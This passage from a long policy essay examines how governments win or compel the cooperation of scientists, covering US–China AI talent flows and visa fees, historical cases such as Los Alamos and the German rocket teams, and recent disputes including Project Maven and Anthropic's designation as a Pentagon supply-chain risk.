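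It is harder to say whether any of this helped China overtake the United States. Flynn and colleagues found no similar fall in productivity among researchers in China, which would mean that the United States lost ground. But Jia and colleagues found that the fields that suffered most grew more slowly in both countries than in 48 others, and that the link was, if anything, stronger for China, though they treat this result as suggestive. If cutting ties weakens science in both countries, their ranking may not change.

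The studies cover science in general or medicine, and AI may be less exposed. Frontier companies don't depend on federal grants, so their staff don't risk making mistakes on grant forms. Of the 100 elite Chinese AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed through these years, 87 stayed in the United States. But engineers and computer scientists were among the more fearful groups in the survey. The American share of top AI researchers has also shrunk mainly because people didn't come, so the fall in doctoral students could matter more to AI than the departures do.

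### Who can still come

In May 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to any institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which the armed forces draw on civilian technology. Undergraduates were exempt, and President Biden kept the order. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the order could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. Because the restriction is based on a person's ties to an institution, a student of machine learning at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which does a lot of defence research, is likely to be refused whatever she thinks of the Chinese government. Some of the people kept out might have worked on weapons, but if the others would have stayed in America at close to the usual rate, the order increases the number of researchers available to China's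 laboratories every year.

The H-1B visa, which lets American employers hire skilled foreigners for a few years, affects people from every country. In September 2025 Trump ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which had cost employers between $2,000 and $5,000. A judge in Washington upheld the order that December (Bloomberg Law, *Fight Over Trump's $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Moves to Appeals Court*, 2025). In June 2026 another federal judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled for 20 states and voided the fee (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). The government kept charging it for some weeks, until an appeals court stopped it on 24 July (University of Michigan, *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated*, 2026). In September Trump extended the order for a year, although the government could not collect the fee while two appeals were pending (Reuters, *Trump extends push for US$100,000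 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026).

The order would probably have cost frontier companies little even if it had survived. It exempted foreigners already in the country on student visas, and an American doctorate is a common route into these companies. An H-1B visa initially lasts three years, so the fee works out to about $33,000 a year. That adds about 3 percent to the cost of employing a researcher paid $1 million, but about 50 percent for a university researcher paid $65,000.

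In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed a fee of $103,265 for every petition under the annual cap on H-1B visas, including those for people with advanced American degrees. As written, it would apparently cover the graduates whom Trump's order spared. Google could still pay, but a start-up hiring five new PhDs would owe more than half a million dollars before any of them started work.

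Fewer students are now arriving to become those graduates. American universities surveyed by the Institute of International Education had 17 percent fewer new international students in autumn 2025 than a year before. In May 2025 the State Department had paused new student visa interviews for several weeks and announced that it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of some Chinese students, though Trump later said that Chinese students were welcome. The survey covers all subjects, so it can't show how many future AI researchers stayed away. The strongest applicants may be the least easily put off, but they also have the most offers from elsewhere.

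People kept out of a country can still work for its companies from abroad. Reuters notes that Alphabet, Google's parent, is among the large users of H-1B visas that have moved to expand in India. Britta Glennon, one of Flynn's co-authors, found in earlier work that multinational companies responded to H-1B limits by hiring more people abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. An engineer in Bangalore who works for Google still contributes to an American model. But she can leave for a local company more easily than a colleague in California whose visa depends on their employer, and she won't found a start-up in San Francisco.

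### Yao Shunyu's departure from Anthropic

Companies can put off researchers with their own statements about China. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies under majority Chinese ownership and described China as an adversarial nation. Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who had worked on its Claude models for less than a year, left for Google DeepMind that month. He wrote in a blog post that his strong disagreement with Anthropic's anti-China statements was about 40 percent of his reason for leaving, and that he believed most people at the company would disagree with them too.

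This is one person's account, and by his own estimate most of his reasons for leaving were different. The United States did not lose him, because he moved from one American AI developer to another. A different researcher whose name is also written Yao Shunyu in English left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in December 2025, and news stories sometimes confuse the two. Only the move to Tencent took experience from an American frontier lab to China. The physicist could get away from Anthropic's language by moving to Google, but that would not have been enough if he had objected to the American government's language.

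## Winning researchers' cooperation, and how it compares with coercion

A government that can't or won't hold researchers by force has to offer them something. According to a 2021 survey quoted by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, professional opportunities, lifestyle and culture, the political climate and personal relations all shape where top AI researchers want to work. That list doesn't include a wish to help the host government, which usually isn't necessary. A researcher who moves to California for the salary and computing power strengthens the American position whatever she thinks of the US government. Governments need more than researchers' presence when they want something a company wouldn't do on its own, such as building a weapon or keeping a discovery secret.

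Scientists put a high value on the freedom to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers that young biologists had received from different employers. Offers from companies that let their researchers publish paid about 25 percent less, and differences in ability can't explain the gap because he compared offers made to the same person. A state that wants secret work therefore has to pay more or rely on some other motive, such as patriotism or fear of an enemy.

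### Refugees at Los Alamos

Many refugee physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared a German bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, whom many of the refugees knew personally, was still in Germany. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The American government did not have to persuade these refugees that a Nazi victory would be dangerous. Enrico Fermi, for example, had left Italy because its new racial laws threatened his Jewish wife.

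The project also offered equipment that no university could buy and the chance to work with many of the world's best physicists. The scientists had to bargain for some of their freedom. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, planned to put the scientists at Los Alamos in uniform. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and Bacher joined on the condition that his resignation would take effect the day the laboratory became military. It never did. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, also held a weekly meeting where scientists from different groups discussed one another's problems, although Groves wanted each scientist to know only what his own work required.

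In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, a physicist following the Allied armies in search of the German nuclear project, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Few people at Los Alamos heard this, but they all knew when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The refugees' reason for coming was gone, yet almost nobody left. Joseph Rotblat, who had resigned some months earlier, was a rare exception. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the laboratory had never worked harder than in the weeks between the German surrender and the use of the bomb. At the time of the surrender, the first test was about two months away, the war with Japan continued, and people wanted to know whether the bomb would work.

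Szilard, at the project's Chicago laboratory, by contrast, later wrote that once he stopped worrying about what Germany might do to America, he began to worry about what America might do to other countries. When the war ended, most of the senior scientists went back to universities. Hans Bethe declined to return full-time for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and agreed to work on it only after the Korean War began the next year. Fear of an enemy seems to keep people working for as long as they believe in the threat, and then until they finish what they have started, which was long enough for a project that lasted three years.

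### Salaries, shares and grants in China

Chinese AI companies rely mostly on money. According to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese business article, a few people on each company's model team have packages worth more than 100 million yuan a year (about $14 million). The article puts another 10 to 20 people at each large company above 10 million yuan, the best new graduates at 5 million or more, and ordinary researchers at 2 to 3 million. Graduate pay has risen very fast, with the top offers in ByteDance's graduate programme going from about 1.5 million yuan in 2024 to more than 6 million in 2026, according to China Newsweek's *毕业年薪百万，大厂抢人大战* (2026). The magazine also heard that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had invited students from a Tsinghua laboratory to dinner at his home and discussed their papers in detail.

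These salaries are less extravagant than they look. Yang Ling of Peking University says in Yicai Global's *AI PhD Holders From China's Top Universities Enjoy Pay Boom* that a single experiment can cost from several million to tens of millions of yuan, so a researcher who prevents one or two pointless experiments has earned their salary. A headhunter in the 华尔街见闻 article reckons that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run, the long first stage of building a model. Paying each of them 20 million yuan a year would cost less than $600 million, whereas Huawei's Horinger data centre cost an estimated $6.4 billion. The figure of 200 is one recruiter's guess, but even if there were three times as many, their pay for a year would be less than a third of the data centre's cost.

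Chip companies make more use of shares. Cambricon, which designs AI chips, gave 124 core employees shares worth an average of 5.57 million yuan each, and a second plan, running to 2028, covers 85 percent of its workforce (Stan, *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares*, 2026). A similar plan at the chip-equipment maker AMEC covers more than 97 percent. Cambricon's second plan is less generous than its first. Staff have to pay 750 yuan a share, compared with a market price of 1,128 yuan when the company announced the plan (凤凰网, *批量制造富豪，450家上市公司拼命发钱*, 2026). If the market price fell by a third, the shares would give staff no reason to stay. Share prices can fall that far quickly. The robot maker Unitree's fell 46 percent from its first-day peak within days of listing in August.

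This money does more to move people between Chinese companies than to keep them in China. Over the past year, more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's leading internet companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main model team, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. These moves hurt ByteDance but not China, which may even gain as know-how spreads between companies.

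Chinese state money for recruitment goes largely to researchers returning home. The Young Thousand Talents programme offered recruits 500,000 yuan tax-free and a research grant of 1 to 3 million yuan. Reuters reported in 2023 that a newer programme, Qiming, typically paid signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan and helped recruits buy a home. For some researchers, the laboratory matters more than the bonus. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles in 2020 for a lavishly funded AI institute in Beijing, after years in which his ideas had been marginal in America. An American court sentenced Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, for concealing his links to a Chinese talent programme. He is now rebuilding his work in Shenzhen with resources he didn't have at Harvard, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

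Some of the most valuable returnees want to start their own companies. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, told his doctoral supervisor that he would regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't at least try, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). A government can do little to create that wish, but it can make starting a company easier.

### Police contracts and facial recognition

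Governments can also win companies over by being good customers. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to Chinese facial-recognition companies that sold to the police. They combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. They also used records of new software.

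Local police bought more facial recognition in the months after unrest. Unrest might be more common where AI companies were already booming, so Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the unrest predicted by local weather, which affects whether people protest, and found similar results. They then followed companies before and after their first police contract from a place with recent unrest. Before the contract, these companies were not pulling ahead of others. Two years after it, they had produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. The increase included software for commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting.

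Companies that won contracts from other government bodies in the same places gained less, so good connections alone don't explain the benefit. It probably comes from data. A company that works for the police gets access to government footage, and what it learns from the footage also improves the products it sells to everyone else.

Economists have long expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, partly because inventors fear that the ruler will take what they build. But a ruler who needs the technology has a reason to leave its makers alone. Beraja and colleagues describe the new products as mostly small inventions, however, and don't believe that repression is the main source of China's progress in AI. Facial recognition also suits this arrangement unusually well because police footage is exactly the data it needs, while a general-purpose model learns mostly from text and code. The study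 followed companies rather than their staff, so it doesn't show how the engineers felt about the work.

### The NSA and the American laboratories

The best current example of cooperation on the American side is in codebreaking. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google have been telling the US government that their models are making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects America's own, asked them to pause the research. Sources in a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, said that Anthropic has held back since October and Google since November. They said that OpenAI had paused too, but VandeHei found it unclear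 whether all the companies did.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which seems to be a polite objection to pausing.

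The government could hardly have obtained this information by force. It didn't know the weaknesses existed, so it could not have ordered anyone to report them. A company that expected punishment for bad news might have withheld the discovery.

It is harder to say how freely the companies cooperated, because the government buys their products and has some control over what they release. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that refused a request about cryptography would have to wonder how the government would treat its next model. There are no reports that the NSA threatened anyone, and the companies had volunteered the information. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government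 was right to make these decisions, but he would have had good reason to say so even if he disagreed. An American laboratory can't easily move its data centres abroad, and when a company has no good alternative, it is hard to tell whether it agrees or is only resigned.

A company's consent also doesn't mean that its researchers consent. According to Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, one source told Reuters that Anthropic's researchers were privately very frustrated by the pause. They worry that Chinese laboratories will catch up. Their freedom to resign makes their position very different from that of anyone under an exit ban, but they didn't choose the policy.

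The NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold a security clearance before doing sensitive cryptographic work, and to show the agency any important findings first. Experts told Reuters that a clearance rule would probably shut foreign staff out of the research, even their own. Because American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad, this could turn a cooperative arrangement into the kind of exclusion through which America has lost scientists before. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, doubts that the rules could work because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding or how anyone would enforce them.

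### German specialists after 1945

The closest thing to a test of cooperation against coercion began after the Second World War, when the victors divided up Germany's weapons engineers. Under Operation Paperclip, the United States hired about 1,600 German scientists and engineers. Wernher von Braun and roughly 120 members of his V-2 missile team went to Fort Bliss in Texas on short contracts. For several years the army had little for them to do beyond helping to launch captured V-2s. In 1950 it moved them to Huntsville, Alabama, where they developed the Redstone missile. A rocket based on the Redstone launched the first American satellite in January 1958, and in the 1960s the group led the development of the Saturn V, which took astronauts to the Moon. Most stayed for life, and the group trained many of the American engineers who succeeded them.

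The Soviet Union also started by hiring German specialists. Helmut Gröttrup, a guidance engineer who had worked closely with von Braun, turned down the Americans in 1945 and took a well-paid job in the Soviet zone, partly because it let him stay in Germany with his family. On the evening of 21 October 1946, his Soviet employers gave their German staff a party. Before dawn the next day, soldiers came to the guests' homes and put them on trains to the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities deported more than 2,000 specialists that day, along with their families.

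Gröttrup and many of the other rocket engineers ended up on an island in Lake Seliger, north-west of Moscow. In the autumn of 1947 they helped Soviet engineers launch V-2s, and two of them tracked down a fault that was sending the missiles off course. After that they designed several longer-range missiles. The Soviet government kept the Germans away from secret work and built none of their missiles, although its own engineers probably took some ideas from the drawings. By about 1951 the Germans had little left to do. Nearly all of them had gone home by the end of 1953, and Western intelligence officers were waiting to question them.

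Hiring worked much better than coercion for rockets, but the evidence from jet engines is less clear. In Kuibyshev, on the Volga, deported engineers from the German companies Junkers and BMW did much of the early work on the NK-12, a turboprop that still powers Russia's Tu-95 bombers. France hired another group of BMW engineers, under Hermann Oestrich, and they developed the Atar engine that later powered the Mirage III fighter. Both groups had a definite task and plenty of support, and both succeeded. But Oestrich stayed and became a French citizen, while the Germans in Kuibyshev left as soon as the Soviet Union let them.

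People who leave take their knowledge with them. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, helped develop an excellent centrifuge for enriching uranium. The authorities kept him away from secret work for a couple of years before his release in 1956 so that his knowledge would go out of date, but it didn't. He rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia within a few years, and centrifuges of his type spread around the world.

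The comparison between the two rocket teams is a seriously flawed test of cooperation against coercion. Von Braun and most of his senior people had surrendered to the Americans, so the Soviet Union started with a weaker group of Germans. It also had excellent rocket engineers of its own, above all Sergei Korolev, and would have had security reasons to keep foreigners out however they had arrived. Although the United States kept the better Germans, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, four months before von Braun's satellite, with no Germans left on its programme.

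Paperclip's engineers did not choose entirely freely either, since the alternative was unemployment in a ruined country. At first the army read their mail and escorted them when they left the base. The United States also offered some of them an escape from their past. Thousands of concentration-camp prisoners had died building V-2s, and American officials rewrote some of the Germans' files to get them past the rules against admitting committed Nazis.

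### Where each method works better

| | Winning cooperation | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Departures stopped | Some, as long as the offer stays competitive | Nearly all, but only among the people it covers and while it lasts |
| Effort on open-ended work | Usually high | Uneven, better when people share the aim |
| Candour about bad news | Good if admitting a problem is cheap | Poor if officials treat problems as sabotage |
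| Newcomers attracted | Many | Few, and some people leave early |
| Speed | Slow to assemble a team, except in wartime | Fast when the goal is already known |

The deportations of October 1946 secured 2,000 people for the Soviet Union but frightened off others it might have hired. Many specialists who were still in the Soviet zone moved west to avoid being deported too.

Effort is harder to compel when nobody knows what success should look like, because officials can't tell idleness from bad luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of researchers work hard and half do the minimum. On a well-defined task, such as building an engine to a known specification, 95 percent of the hard workers and 30 percent of the others succeed. Only 1 in 15 of those who fail has worked hard, so punishment for failure falls mostly on people who did the minimum. On an open-ended problem, perhaps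 30 percent of the hard workers and 10 percent of the others succeed. Then 7 in 16 of those who fail have worked hard, and the threat of punishment mainly leads people to choose safer problems. This fits the record of the Soviet sharashkas, which produced good bombers to order.

A similar calculation applies to bad news. An engineer who finds a flaw can admit it now and pay a penalty *A*, or keep quiet and pay a larger penalty *L* if the flaw comes to light later, which happens with probability *p*. Admitting it makes sense when

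*A* < *p* × *L*.

If the penalty for admitting a problem (*A*) is 5 and the penalty for being caught hiding it (*L*) is 20, the engineer speaks up whenever the chance of discovery is above 25 percent. If *A* is 15, that chance has to be above 75 percent. Doubling both penalties doesn't change either threshold. People keep quiet when admitting a problem is almost as dangerous as hiding it, however harsh or mild the penalties are overall.

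Los Alamos is a good example of a low *A*. In 1944 Emilio Segrè, a refugee from Italy, found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the bomb design the laboratory had worked on for more than a year. Oppenheimer abandoned the design that July and reorganised the laboratory around a different one, and nobody accused Segrè of wrecking the programme. In Moscow the next year, Pyotr Kapitsa complained to Stalin about how Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, treated scientists, and later lost his institute.

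Financial rewards can also discourage people from reporting problems. Stan reports that Cambricon has tied one of its share plans to a revenue target of roughly $14.8 billion. If an engineer there reports a serious flaw in a new chip, she and all her colleagues stand to lose a good deal of money. This is a milder problem than fear of the police, but it could matter in a frontier laboratory where people hold millions in shares and the problem concerns safety.

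### The case for coercion

The best argument for coercion is the Soviet atomic bomb programme, which relied heavily on it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after starting an all-out effort in a country devastated by war. That same month, the Central Intelligence Agency had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The test ended the American monopoly.

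Spies gave the Soviet Union the American design, but that doesn't fully explain how quickly it built a bomb. Britain also knew a great deal about the American bomb, because British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and it used free scientists who believed in the project. Yet Britain took longer than Beria's physicists, testing a bomb in October 1952, almost six years after its government decided to build one in January 1947.

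The Soviet atomic project's advantage over Britain's lay mostly in its scale. David Holloway quotes a 1950 CIA estimate that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the Soviet project, most of them in mining. Britain could not spare nearly that many. Coercion clearly sped up mining and construction, and it let Stalin take what he needed from the rest of the economy. It is much less clear that coercion sped up the work of the physicists, most of whom wanted their country to have the bomb. The United States went from the start of the Manhattan Project to its first test in less than three years, without a design to copy or forced labour.

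Forced labour of that kind would do little to help a state lead in AI, because prisoners can't make advanced chips. The modern equivalent of Stalin's priorities would be an order that all of a country's AI companies pool their chips and staff in one project. A government could give such an order without threatening any researchers. Pooling might save time for a country that was behind and knew what it wanted to copy, but it would also remove the competition between companies.

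### Offering money and closing the door

Most programmes both reward researchers and coerce them. The Soviet government gave Nikolaus Riehl, a German chemist who purified uranium for its bomb, its highest civilian honour and a house outside Moscow, but he could not go home until 1955. The American army paid von Braun but read his letters. China now offers graduates 6 million yuan a year, but it makes some of its leading AI researchers ask permission to travel.

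When a state combines coercion with incentives, its controls discourage researchers abroad from returning and so raise the pay needed to attract them. A Chinese researcher in California might, for example, be willing to give up 3 million yuan a year to avoid travel restrictions. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that they will apply to her, an extra 600,000 yuan a year should make up for the risk, and a company like ByteDance can easily afford that. But the restrictions apply to the people the state considers most important. A star researcher who is certain to face them would want the full 3 million, and one who fears that the rules will get worse may refuse any offer.

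## When researchers dissent or refuse to work for the state

A researcher can accept a government's money, live under its travel rules and still decline a particular piece of work. Refusal costs the state a capability only if enough people refuse, nobody can easily replace them, and no rival firm takes the work. As a rough formula, the share of the capability that the state loses is

*s* × (1 − *c*) × (1 − *r*),

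where *s* is the share of the work that the refusers were doing, *c* is the part of it that colleagues or new recruits take over, and *r* is the part of the remaining gap that other organisations fill. Suppose a tenth of a team refuses, colleagues cover 80 percent of the missing work, and other firms make up three quarters of the rest. The state loses 0.5 percent. If a rival can do the whole job, the state loses nothing even when everyone refuses. Handing work over takes time, though, so a refusal can cause a delay that the formula leaves out.

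### Los Alamos and Chicago

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was unhappy about working on a bomb but feared that Germany might build one first. He recalls in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he resigned after learning in late 1944 that the Germans had given up long before. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Security officers had a thick dossier accusing him of spying, according to his account in Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009). American officials nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, according to the online archive Digital Commonwealth.

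Rotblat was one of well over a thousand technical staff, and the first test went ahead seven months after he left. The order to keep quiet helped ensure that no colleagues followed his example, since they didn't know why he had gone. Counting resignations also misses people who never joined. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, and Franco Rasetti, Enrico Fermi's old collaborator, both turned down invitations to work on the bomb, but the Allies had enough other physicists to manage without them.

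Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected without leaving. In June 1945 a committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would make other countries distrust the United States and start an arms race. Franck had joined the project on the condition that he could put his views to senior officials. He took the report to Washington, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, did not see him. The government could replace Franck's advice even more easily than it could have replaced his work, because other physicists disagreed with him. Days later four of them, including Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

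In July 1945, 70 Chicago scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had rejected them. In a poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory, 46 percent favoured a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender, and another 37 percent preferred a demonstration elsewhere. General Groves held the petition back until August, and Truman apparently never saw it.

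Nobody in Chicago threatened to stop work, and a strike there would have achieved little because the laboratory had already built the first reactor and worked out how to extract plutonium. A walkout at Los Alamos might have delayed the bomb, but Oppenheimer discouraged people from circulating the petition there.

### The German uranium project

Germany's project had far fewer physicists than the American one, so a refusal by its leaders could have harmed it much more. Historians still disagree about whether they refused. In *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), Robert Jungk suggested that Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues had kept the bomb from Hitler on moral grounds. Thomas Powers made the fullest case for this in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), arguing that Heisenberg exaggerated the difficulties to officials. The best evidence for this view is from 1941, when the physicist Fritz Houtermans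 asked a refugee to tell the Americans that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work.

Niels Bohr remembered Heisenberg differently. In letters he drafted but never sent, which his family released in 2002, Bohr wrote that when Heisenberg visited him in Copenhagen in 1941, Heisenberg expected Germany to win and gave the impression that it was doing all it could to develop atomic weapons.

The Farm Hall transcripts are the other main evidence. British intelligence held ten German scientists in a country house near Cambridge for six months from July 1945 and secretly recorded their conversations. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe it. That evening he said a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, whereas the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker suggested they had failed because the physicists had not wanted to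 succeed. Otto Hahn, who had discovered fission, replied that he didn't believe that.

Jeremy Bernstein and Paul Lawrence Rose, who both wrote books on the project, take the one-ton figure as proof that Heisenberg had never understood how a bomb works. That would explain why he didn't build one, even if he had no moral objections. But a German army report of February 1942 had estimated that 10 to 100 kilograms were needed, and Heisenberg himself reached a roughly correct answer within about a week of Hiroshima. His error, though real, therefore can't be the whole explanation.

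The historian Mark Walker puts more weight on resources. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and stopped treating the project as urgent. The Manhattan Project employed more than 120,000 people. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that he would not have had the moral courage to ask his government for a workforce that large.

Kurt Diebner's career weakens Powers's argument that Heisenberg held back. Diebner led a rival German group, and nobody has suggested that he held back. His reactor experiments were in some ways better than Heisenberg's, but he also failed to build a working reactor, because he was short of uranium and heavy water. So even if Heisenberg was deliberately slow, someone else was available to do the work. Error and scarcity therefore explain most of the German failure.

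Powers may still be right that Heisenberg's advice discouraged officials. In 1942 very few people could tell a German minister whether a bomb was feasible, and an expert who overstates the difficulty can delay a project more than one who resigns. That kind of refusal leaves almost no evidence, which is partly why the argument has lasted so long.

### From Project Maven to Microsoft

AI workers' best-known success is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. After the contract became public in March 2018, about 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

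Google had good business reasons to give in, because the contract was tiny by its standards and the company was competing hard for AI researchers who might have gone elsewhere. But the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies, mainly the data-analysis firm Palantir, and in 2025 it raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion. The protest changed what Google did for seven years, but at most it delayed the military's programme. By early 2026 Palantir's Maven software included Anthropic's Claude, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

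*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles in February 2025. The company had also made protest harder. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Layoffs and the prospect that AI might replace engineers also weakened the staff's position.

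Microsoft's staff had more visible success in 2025. They had protested for months against the company's work for the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several of them, including some who had occupied its president's office. In September, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft credited the newspaper rather than the protesters. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, so the decision may have caused Israel little inconvenience beyond the move.

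### The threat to leave OpenAI

AI workers showed their greatest collective power in a dispute unrelated to the military. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs. Five days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to reinstate him.

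Nearly everyone at OpenAI had signed the threat to leave, and the board could not have rebuilt the team. In Gehlbach's model of exit and voice, a walkout in this situation leaves the leaders with almost nothing. The job offers made the threat easy to carry out. The signers also had a financial reason to want Altman back, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

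The episode is a poor guide to how much power researchers have over a state. Microsoft's offer made the threat very dangerous to OpenAI's board, but if the staff had accepted it, they would have kept building models in the same country. They would have had to stop the work or take it abroad to deprive the United States of a capability, and either would have been a much greater sacrifice than signing a letter. The figure of over 90 percent is best read as an upper limit on refusal, reached when refusing required almost no sacrifice and most of the staff stood to gain from it.

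### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The largest dispute so far over military AI began with a company's refusal. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a particular use.

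In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, kept the company's restrictions on autonomous warfare and surveillance but gave up most of the others. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

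On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that these concerns were "understandable" but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

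Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. The company says this has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

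Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, and ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei on 4 March, just after the designation, to say the two sides were "very close".

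On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law is broader, and the majority held that it covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive. Anthropic had shown that it can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority replied that Anthropic still shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old ones forever. The judges also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

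The difference between the two laws explains why one designation could fall and the other survive, but not why one court saw retaliation and the other a contract dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings of this kind in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). For now, the remaining designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems.

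### Who supplied the military instead

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, and Elon Musk's xAI also accepted "all lawful use". On 1 May, nine weeks after the ban, the Pentagon said eight companies had agreed to put AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. According to Breaking Defense, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that relying on one partner had been irresponsible and that he now had "diversity of supply". In July, Senator Warren's office complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about the limits in these contracts.

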